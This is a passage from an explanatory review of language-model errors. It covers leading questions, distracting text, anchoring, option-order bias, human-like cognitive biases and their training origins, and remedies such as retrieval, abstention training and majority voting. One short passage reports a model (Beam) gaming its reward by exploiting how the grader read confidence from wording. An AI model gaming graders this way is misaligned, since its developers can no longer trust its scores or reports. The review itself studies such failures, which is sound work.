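The model in this example says yes to every question and gets half the answers right. Negating a question reverses the correct answer without changing the category it names, so asking both versions reveals a habit of saying yes.

Other versions add a premise from the case. One mentions that the user is starting a small-claims action, then asks whether this is a courts question. Another mentions that the user is dissatisfied with the closed shop, then asks whether it is a consumer question. Kim and colleagues call a leading question alone the root level, a premise with a neutral question the propositional level, and a premise with a leading question the global level.

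The right category is debatable here. Kim and colleagues define "consumer" to include small claims about the quality of a service, so "yes" could be a reasonable answer for both categories.

Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the law, finance and medicine cases, using greedy decoding and no reasoning stage. They averaged only 52 to 61% on the yes-or-no questions. A program that always answered yes would score 50%, so these averages show little more than a weak ability to resist agreeing.

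The multiple-choice results are more informative. The model received the same kinds of leading question but had to pick one of four answers. A neutral version of the question favoured none of the answers. The first two columns of figures below are for leading questions without an added premise.

| Model | Accuracy when the question names the right answer | Accuracy when it names a wrong answer | Average over all versions | Cases with every version right |
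|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 80% | 44% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% | 48% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 41% | 53% | 10% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70% | 55% | 60% | 35% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% | 60% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 58% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 59% | 31% |

With a neutral question, the models were right 55 to 62% of the time. When the question named an answer, most models shifted strongly toward it, and the smaller models shifted most. Llama 3.1 8B was 50 points more accurate when the question named the right answer than when it named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 6 points. The larger model gained less from a correct hint and lost less from a wrong one. Kim and colleagues pool law, medicine and finance, so their results can't show whether medical answers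 are easier to sway than legal ones.

Misleading premises alone seemed to do little harm. When the premise favoured a wrong answer but the question did not, accuracy was 67 to 85%, surprisingly higher than with a neutral question. The published templates may explain this. Kim and colleagues describe the question in this condition as neutral, but in the template it still names the right answer ("Is this A based on ⟨B⟩?"). If the multiple-choice questions followed that template, each misleading premise was accompanied by a correct hint. When both the premise and the question favoured a wrong answer, accuracy was 35 to 59%, about the same as with the leading question alone.

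For the robot tasks, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini and varied the stated purpose. For example, the robot was told to put a candle and other objects on a table either "for decoration" or "for clearing the table". It completed 55% of the work on average with a fitting purpose, 52% with an unfitting one and 56% with the original instruction. The gap was widest, at 6 points, in versions that combined both kinds of framing. In one of those, the robot was told that putting the objects on the table was inappropriate and then ordered to do it, which is closer to a contradictory order than to a leading question.

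### Strict accuracy

Under strict accuracy, a case counts as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. Strict accuracy ranged from 1% to 35% in the multiple-choice format (last column of the table) and was zero for all nine models in the yes-or-no format.

The number of versions makes this a severe standard. Each case has about 33 questions in multiple choice and 63 in the yes-or-no format. Suppose a model has an independent 98% chance of answering each one correctly. Its chances of a perfect set are

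multiple choice: 0.98³³ = 0.51

yes or no: 0.98⁶³ = 0.28

A model that is nearly always right would therefore fail most of the yes-or-no cases.

The errors in FramingQA were not independent, however. Kim and colleagues calculated how often each model would get every version of a case right if its errors were unrelated. For Llama 3.1 70B in multiple choice, the expected rate was 0.00005%, but the observed rate was 40%. (The main results give 31%, and the paper does not explain the difference.) With either figure, the errors cluster heavily, as the model answers every version of some cases correctly and fails repeatedly on others.

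Clustering shows that scattered slips are not the main source of the errors, but it does not show that wording is the main source, because a model that cannot classify a case will fail most versions of it however the question is worded. The neutral question helps to separate the two explanations. The models answered 55 to 62% of neutral questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B got every version right in 31% of cases. Llama therefore got every version right in about half of the cases it could classify when asked neutrally. For Gemma 3 4B, the figure was about one in 40.

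Faulty questions account for some of the rest. One template reads "Given ⟨A⟩, is this not A?" The expected answer is "no" when A is right, though many English speakers would say "yes" and mean the same thing. A single question like this can reduce a case's score to zero. Strict accuracy suits a developer who needs a classification to hold for every user. The patient will ask only once or twice, so the difference in results between questions that name the right answer and questions that name a wrong one is more useful to her.

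### Newer models and clinical evidence

FramingQA leaves out reasoning models, but *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) includes them. It reports accuracy on false claims at five levels of presupposition, or how strongly the question takes the claim for granted. From the lowest level to the highest, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 73% to 16% without reasoning and from 79% to 30% with medium reasoning. Qwen 3 32B's accuracy with reasoning fell from 79% to 53%. Reasoning helped both models at every level, but strongly loaded questions still often misled them.

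In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the patient's. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked paired questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged which conclusion each reply drew from the trials. The conclusions matched in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

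Most of the disagreement would therefore have occurred without any change of wording. The opposite wording added about 4 points, or about 8 in four-turn conversations. In those conversations, the user also reported a friend's experience and online testimonials, then announced a decision, so the longer test mixes leading questions with the social pressure that defines sycophancy.

### Distracting sentences and documents

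Early tests of irrelevant details used arithmetic. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant information to problems from GSM8K to make a test called GSM-IC. For example, a problem about how many apples Mary has left might also mention her brother's shoe size. *DAGGER* (2026) criticises such additions as easy to filter out when they are unconnected to the problem. Its own Bangla test adds quantities belonging to related people and places.

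*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that the newer models Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini did not get worse at GSM-IC when they reasoned for longer. But GSM-IC problems are easy, and the irrelevant details added to them are short. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models harder tasks and added a random document, a random chat history, or text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

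| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Similar but unhelpful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 82% | 77% | 77% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 75% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67% | 40% | 60% | 61% |

The random chat condition is the closest to a real conversation in which a patient asks about her operation after a long discussion of her holiday. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 12 points in this condition. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the same model lost only 4 points, from 88% to 83%. That is about one problem in 30, so chance could explain it.

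Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, should be treated with caution because it comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and from a harmonic mean over 11 tasks, which gives great weight to the worst score. That model scored 0.8% on one task when given similar but unhelpful text. With an ordinary average, its fall is about 45%. Lee and colleagues also found that, with distractions present, accuracy declined as reasoning grew longer. Part of that decline may be because harder problems take longer to work through.

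### Anchoring

Anchoring occurs when an arbitrary number pulls a later estimate towards it. For example, a model might estimate a higher complication rate after a patient mentions a parking charge of 40 than after a charge of 2. Tests have to make clear that the number is arbitrary, because a model may reasonably move its estimate towards a number that is evidence. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) handles this by presenting the same number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source.

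Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, measured anchoring alongside five other biases in seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The test used 30 management decisions from a larger benchmark, each with and without the feature that triggers the bias. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, and the score was

bias = (average answer with trigger − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

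with the sign set so that a positive score matches the human pattern. Anchoring averaged 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale, and was positive in all seven models. It was the only one of the six biases to run in the human direction. (Gain-loss framing ran the other way, unlike in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios.)

More reasoning did not reduce anchoring, but the experiment varied the amount of reasoning less than Kraishan intended. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and the two models that reasoned at length ignored the limits. The experiment also included only five anchoring decisions. Results from other studies conflict. According to the review in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation*, Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, while Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models.

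A model's confidence may matter more than its knowledge in resisting an anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confident but wrong, while unconfident models shifted toward it even when they were accurate. The patient should therefore be especially wary with a number such as her hospital's complication rate, because the model has little reason to be confident about it.

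### Option order

The position bias seen in forced choices between two outcomes also affects multiple-choice tests. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported large effects in early models. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) gives their range as gaps of about 13% to 85%, while *GYROval* (2026) gives 13% to 75%. In *SCOPE* (2025), GPT and Llama models most often picked the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro most often picked the last.

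A model's preference for an answer option may come partly from the option's label rather than its position. A bias toward the label "A" and a bias toward the first option produce the same choices unless the labels are moved. *GYROval* cites evidence that the label matters more, but describes the question as disputed.

A recent model was much steadier on easy questions. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the options changed Gemma 4 31B's answer on 0 to 2.4% of items. The three sets had only 58 to 106 items each, and the model got at least 96% of the answers right, so few items were difficult for it. Order matters more when no option is clearly best. *CCD-Bench* (2025) asked 17 models to choose among ten responses to a dilemma, representing different cultures. When models chose the response from one group of cultures, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance,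 although the study classes its position effects as negligible.

An average can hide these changes too. The Korean study asked a 27-billion-parameter model questions about social stereotypes and included "unknown" among the options. Using one fixed order of the options instead of all three changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining when the order changed.

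## How far the errors resemble human biases, and where training produces them

Framing effects and anchoring got their names from research on people, and models may have learned similar biases from human writing. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) note that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training text. Fine-tuning could also add or strengthen biases if the people who rate a model's answers reward their own leanings. Or the resemblance may be superficial, and many of a model's errors may be unlike those people make. These explanations can all be partly right, since pretraining could create a tendency that appears only after fine-tuning, in a model that also makes errors people don't.

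### Early tests with psychology puzzles

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from well-known experiments. It solved six, and on the other six it made the mistakes that people usually make. For example, it judged that an outspoken, politically active woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which breaks the conjunction rule.

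The resemblance to human biases broke down when Binz and Schulz altered the problems they gave GPT-3. One problem states that 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. When they asked how likely it was that a taxi in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. On the original problems, it may have been repeating published answers.

To rule that out, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, used 200 new puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. Many people subtract $40 from $200 and say the cooker costs $160, but it costs $80.

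The earliest models mostly gave wrong answers other than the tempting one. The tempting error became more common as models grew, reaching 84.5% of answers from the largest GPT-3 models, but almost vanished in later models. ChatGPT solved 79.5% of the puzzles, while GPT-4 solved 97% and gave the tempting answer only 2% of the time. A low rate of human-like errors can therefore mean either that a model reasons well or that it cannot follow the problem at all.

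Hagendorff and Fabi argue that copying human text explains only part of this pattern, because the puzzles were new. A model could not have memorised the answers to new puzzles, but it could still have learned a habit from text, such as subtracting whenever two prices appear together. The researchers also could not establish why the errors disappeared in the newer models, since OpenAI had not published the details of its training. They thought OpenAI was more likely to have trained those models on step-by-step reasoning in general than on puzzles of this kind.

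A year later, in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi separated the mistakes people usually make from all other mistakes. They gave seven models 12 classic tasks, ten times each. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the usual human mistakes.

| Model | Right | Wrong in the usual human way | Wrong in another way | Human share of wrong answers |
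|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 4% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 2 | 65% | 13% | 22% | 37% |
| Bard | 59% | 8% | 33% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 3% | 70% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 17% | 61% | 22% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20% | 0% | 38% | 0% |

Llama 2 70B gave no answer 42% of the time. In every model, most wrong answers came from faulty logic or arithmetic, or from a conclusion that contradicted the model's own correct reasoning.

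Differences in method may explain why this result seems to contradict Binz and Schulz, who found only human mistakes in the standard problems. They took one answer per problem at a temperature of zero, and some of their problems offered only a few options, which makes a wrong answer more likely to match the human one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also judged the written reasoning, which can go wrong in many more ways. Their tasks were famous, so GPT-4 may have memorized some of the answers it got right. All of these models are now several generations old.

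### Newer models and human choices

In Ge and colleagues' lottery experiment, where reasoning models were steadier than conversational ones, no leading model closely matched the human participants. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. The conversational models' choices correlated with one another at more than 0.8, far more than they did with people's choices.

People's choices had a correlation of 0.14 with those of the payoff-maximising agent. Both people and conversational models therefore depart from that standard, but mostly in different ways. Ge and colleagues suggest, however, that the human figure is so low because their three pairs of lotteries bring out departures from payoff maximisation. They also compared repeated answers from one model with the choices of a crowd. If 60% of people pick a lottery, a model that picks it every time agrees with the majority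 but doesn't match the 60%, which can lower the correlation between them. All the leading models became more human-like when given a list of past payoffs instead of the probabilities.

### Saying no and doing nothing

Models can also show a human bias more strongly than people do. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. As Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models showed more omission bias than people, meaning that they favoured inaction more in moral dilemmas.

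The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. In dilemmas based on a Reddit forum, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The four models' answers shifted by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. A model with this tendency might tell the patient not to go ahead with her operation and, if she asks in a new chat, not to cancel it. She would not learn about this from a list of common human biases, but she would see it if she asked both questions.

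Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *OMIT the Action* that Cheung and colleagues used only 13 paired dilemmas. They tested eight models on 218 pairs. In one pair, a friend can end an injured deer's suffering by killing it. One version asks whether you will have your friend kill the deer, and the other asks whether you will stop your friend from killing it. A model that answers "no" to both chooses inaction whether the deer lives or dies. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this in 6% of pairs and Gemma 3 12B in 55%. Larger models did it less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11% for Llama 3.1 70B.

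These figures exaggerate how common the problem is in moral questions generally, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing the parts of five moral philosophies. On average, the eight models answered "no" twice in 30% of the selected pairs, compared with 17% in a random sample of all valid pairs. The scoring also fails to distinguish a bias towards saying "no" from a bias towards inaction, because "no" means inaction in both versions. Cheung and colleagues had found both biases.

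The labels in a prompt can also affect comparisons between models and people on moral questions. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's judgement. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. This criticism applies less to Cheung and colleagues' results, because the biases appeared with several kinds of prompt and dilemma.

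### Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning creates a bias, a base model should lack it and the tuned version should have it. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, made this comparison for three families of models. One of their tests measured the certainty effect, the pull of a guaranteed outcome:

| Version | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Both uncertain | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
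| B certain | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

The second version multiplies both chances by four, so someone who maximises expected utility picks the same letter in both versions, but many people switch from A to B. The bias score is the share of B choices in the second version minus the share in the first.

The bias score was 0.00 for base GPT-3 and 0.67 for a version tuned on instructions and human feedback. In Mistral 7B, it rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning alone. The rise in T5, from 0.09 to 0.17, was not significant. Tuned models were also more likely to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable instead of whether it followed from the premises.

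However, a score near zero doesn't show that a base model chose rationally. In another test, a choice between products, the base GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, whatever it was. A model that ignores the content of the options can't be biased by it. When the researchers showed the base Mistral a few unrelated questions with answers to teach it the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. That model therefore seems to have had the tendency before fine-tuning. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

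Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed more than the tuning between versions of its models, and that the three model families used different tuning data, so the comparison cannot isolate which part of the training was responsible.

Cheung and colleagues had a better comparison, because all three of their models shared the same base, Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the chatbot version showed strong omission and "no" biases, but the base model did not. Neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The biases must therefore depend on the kind of fine-tuning. Maier blames efforts to train the model towards what the company and its users consider good behaviour. That is plausible, but chatbot training uses both example answers and human ratings, and this comparison cannot separate their effects. It also covers only one model family.

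Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. In each pair, the reasoning version came much closer to maximising payoffs. They also tested copies of Olmo saved between stages of fine-tuning. Training on preferences and the later reinforcement learning had no systematic effect, so they suggest that Olmo's two versions diverged in the first stage, when a model learns from worked examples.

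Training in mathematical reasoning may not be enough to keep a model's choices consistent. Olmo's developers built the conversational version from an early copy of the reasoning version, already trained on the reasoning examples. That copy behaved almost exactly like a consistent decision-maker, but its choices became less predictable after tuning on conversational examples. The comparison doesn't show whether the new examples undid part of the earlier training or the model was consistent only while it wrote out its reasoning.

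### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A stronger test is to vary the base model and the tuning data separately. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets their developers had used to tune them. They tuned each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

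The biases could come from the base model or from the instructions used to tune it. Models that share the source of the biases should have similar scores, so the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. For models tuned on the same instructions, the figure was 4%, and for random groupings it was 1%.

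The base model therefore mattered more, and the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned. But 11% is a modest difference, and models with the same base still varied a lot. Random seeds account for some of this variation. With the same base and instructions, a bias could be close to zero with one seed and much higher with another.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Their design supports a narrower claim, that something about the base model matters more than the choice of instructions. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, so the experiment can't show that the models absorbed the biases from human writing. It may also understate the effect of tuning, which was lighter than usual. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights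 and cut one set of instructions from 15 million examples to 350,000. Pretraining the same architecture on different texts would be a cleaner test, but they considered it too expensive.

The experiment also does not contradict Cheung and colleagues, because it swapped instructions and did not test training on human ratings. It is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning reveals an existing bias. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on the certainty and belief tests. After their original tuning, T5 moved towards the human pattern on the certainty effect and OLMo moved away from it. With the instructions swapped, most models kept the direction typical of their base model.

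### Why the source matters for a remedy

If a bias depends mainly on the base model, much of it will probably remain when a developer replaces one set of instructions with another. If raters teach a model to say "no", the developer can change what the raters reward, which is far cheaper than repeating pretraining. Cheung and colleagues' results suggest that asking people whether they like each answer is not enough, because a rater who sees only one version of a dilemma cannot notice that the model contradicts itself on the other version.

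Taking the majority answer over several runs reduces independent errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and its errors are independent from run to run, the majority of five answers will be wrong only about 16% of the time. If the model is so biased toward "no" that it gives that answer on every run, the majority answer will also be "no".

A remedy can act at a different stage from the one where the bias arose. Hagendorff and Fabi raised GPT-3's share of correct answers from about 10% to 77.5% by putting 45 solved examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. But later training can undo an improvement, as it may have done in the conversational Olmo, so a developer who removes a bias has to test for it again after each round of tuning.

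## Reducing the failures, and what each remedy costs

A remedy has to fit the cause of the failure. If the model's weights do not contain the complication rate for a patient's hospital, asking five times will not produce it, but giving the model the hospital's report might. If the model recommends surgery in the morning and waiting in the evening for the same patient, the report may not settle the matter, but asking several times would at least reveal the disagreement. Remedies also have drawbacks, such as using more computing time or losing correct answers that the model would otherwise have given.

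### Giving the model documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read a fact instead of recalling it. Jiang and colleagues recommend this to get around the limited storage of a model's weights. But this makes the prompt longer, and some of the passages will be irrelevant. In the *Lost in the Noise* tests, a single random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on hard science questions by 12 points.

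Models also make mistakes when they are given documents that contain the information they need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists scores on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several long documents. Kimi K3 scored 88.7%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 84.0% and Reflection's open model Beam 78.2%. The test supplies the documents, so missing knowledge explains few of these errors. Some may come from faulty reference answers, but most probably come from misreading the text or combining its parts wrongly.

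Pretraining rewards a model for recalling facts, which may be one reason it relies on recall even when the prompt contains better information. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to remove this tendency by replacing the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with labels such as "PERSON184". Each name kept the same label within a document but not across documents. A model trained on this text can learn how sentences and arguments work, but it can't connect facts to specific names. When someone asks a question, a program replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages with labels, then restores the names in the answer.

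The researchers trained an ordinary model and a "knowledgeless" one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, and gave both an optional Wikipedia search tool. The table shows the results on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and on FEVER, a fact-checking test.

| Test | Model | Score | Used the search tool | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 38.2 | 41% | 21.5% |
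| Natural Questions | Knowledgeless | 44.9 | 56% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary | 55.8 | 38% | 18.7% |
| TriviaQA | Knowledgeless | 61.7 | 49% | 11.4% |
| FEVER | Ordinary | 80.6 | 34% | 14.9% |
| FEVER | Knowledgeless | 84.8 | 47% | 8.6% |

The ordinary model searched on fewer than half of the questions. The knowledgeless model searched more and gave fewer unsupported answers, though it still gave some. But it could recall very little, scoring 2.1% on a closed-book test called LAMA, compared with 27.3% for the ordinary model. If a search failed, it would have almost no knowledge to answer from. It would also have little basis for detecting that a web page had confused two hospitals.

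These gains may not carry over to a leading model. The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, and none trained on more than 20 billion tokens, whereas Beam trained on 23.8 trillion. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned their models separately for each test, which users of a general chatbot can't do.

### Training a model to abstain

When no document answers a question, the model needs to abstain. Reflection trained Beam to do this using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right, the same threshold as in AA-Omniscience. A reward of 0.9 for abstaining would raise the threshold to 90%, which would suit the patient better.

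Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs, and Beam rarely abstained at first. Reflection therefore began with examples from the model's own replies, about two thirds of them abstentions. It chose the abstentions from questions that an earlier version of Beam had never answered correctly in repeated attempts. For the reinforcement learning, it discarded any question on which 16 sampled replies all earned the same reward, because the method learns from differences between replies to the same question. These tasks made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning.

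Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. The held-out set for that comparison had only 117 questions. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact but can also lead it to guess, and training reduced this side effect. Of the questions on which Beam abstained at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% incorrectly at high effort before the reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards.

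Reflection says this training adds no facts. On the public questions of the original AA-Omniscience, Beam's net score was 10.8, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 6.6 but well behind GLM 5.3 at 22.6. The training can also go wrong if the grader is easy to fool. An earlier scheme with five levels of reward gave more reward to confident right answers than to hedged ones, and Beam learned to exploit the way the grader inferred confidence from wording. Reflection now uses three levels and counts a hedged guess as an abstention. A labelled estimate therefore gets the same reward as "I don't know", which should make the model less likely to refuse when a rough figure would be useful.

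Abstention can be much more expensive in right answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained six small models to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions on which they had given their own answers the lowest probability. No answer key was needed for the training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but the model answered only 38% of the questions. If it had answered all of them before, the results as shares of all questions were roughly these:

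| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |
| After training | 32% | 6% | 62% |

The model gave up about 24 right answers to avoid 38 wrong ones. That is a good exchange only if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. It would suit the patient but not someone using the model for a pub quiz. The method also misses errors that the model makes with high confidence, which made up 36% of all items in one of the counts by Asaria and colleagues.

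Other training has had smaller side effects. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B learned to abstain on 55.2% of the short factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA, and lost less than 15% of its earlier accuracy. More training of this kind isn't always better. *REIN* (2026) trained models to reflect on their answers before finishing. Several rounds of reflection reduced hallucination further but also led the models to change answers that had been right.

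The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction to abstain when evidence is missing. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), this instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from guessing on a 100-question test that gave them no evidence. It also made them decline 10% of the questions they could have answered. Both models are older, and a model that always declined would have passed the 100-question test, because every question in it called for abstention.

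Abstention and retrieval can work together. Llama 3 8B, given documents for factual questions, had many wrong answers with confidence above 0.8, and it sometimes declined questions that it usually answered correctly on other attempts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, adjusted the training rewards for both faults. For an answer with confidence c, where y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong,

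reward = 2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²

The reward for a wrong answer is about −1.41 at 90% confidence and about −1.05 at 30% confidence. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. It is about 0.48 if five other attempts were all wrong, and about −0.48 if all five were right. This reward scheme reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions, so most of the gap remained, even with documents in the prompt.

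### What voting can fix

Greedy decoding with batch-invariant calculations stops a model's answers from varying between runs, but it made a job take about 60% longer in a test by Thinking Machines Lab. It doesn't make the answer more likely to be right, and rewording the question can still change the answer.

Majority voting makes use of the variation instead. A program samples several answers and keeps the most common one, a method also known as self-consistency. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. Three votes give the right result if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

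3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.7 this is 1.47 − 0.686, or 78.4%. At p = 0.4 it is 0.48 − 0.128, or 35.2%, so voting lowers the accuracy of a model that is wrong more often than right. Adding more votes raises the first figure and lowers the second.

| Chance that one answer is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

These figures apply to a single question, not to a model's overall score. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and has a 40% chance on each of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but three votes would lower it to 67.6%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, with enough votes, a model's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. On a yes-or-no question about surgery, the right answer is the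 most common one only if the model gives it more than half the time. On other questions, the right answer can be the most common one even below 50% if the errors are spread over several answers. For example, if a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six other numbers, voting will usually help.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If n votes have a correlation of ρ with one another, they vary as much as

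n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent votes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten. If the errors they share never make the wrong answer the favourite, a large enough vote still reaches the truth. If a shared error does make it the favourite, a larger vote only makes the wrong result more certain.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested a language model on stock-trading signals and found a correlation of 0.96 among its three votes, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, while a majority of three independent votes would have been right 64.9% of the time.

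Voting has done better on school mathematics and general knowledge. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 open models and compared one answer with the majority of nine, which meant generating nine answers to each question instead of one. Voting raised average accuracy from 87.9% to 91.0% on GSM8K, from 69.9% to 76.8% on MMLU and from 72.6% to 80.6% on a test of common sense. It did not improve accuracy on simple arithmetic, where the models already scored 91.2%.

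Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although this comparison slightly favours the single model because the researchers chose it after seeing the results. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user has no way of telling which one.

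The rule for counting votes can also depend on how harmful an error would be. The patient could require all three answers to agree, rather than a majority, and otherwise treat the question as unsettled. If the answers were independent and each was right 70% of the time, all three would be right in 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 2.7%, so unanimous advice would be right about 93% of the time. She would get no advice in the other 63% of cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models on four tasks to choose voting thresholds when wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful. Correlated errors can change the best threshold, because agreement is weaker evidence when the voters tend to be wrong together.

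### Training for the same answer in every wording

Taking a vote over answers to several wordings of a question can make the result more consistent, but the model must generate several answers each time. Consistency training tries to change the model's weights so that it answers consistently, by rewarding it for giving the same answer to paraphrases. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2026), a recent method that Zhang and colleagues cite in their study of framed advice, is unsupervised, so it needs no answer key.

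Without an answer key, the training can't distinguish a consistent truth from a consistent error. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of wordings, and the training rewards whichever answer is most common. If the training succeeds, the model will be right in every wording. If it had started at 40% and one wrong answer was more common, the same training would make it wrong in every wording. This works like a vote, except that the developer does the extra computation once, during training, and the user no longer sees the disagreement that would have revealed the error.

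### Stating both probabilities

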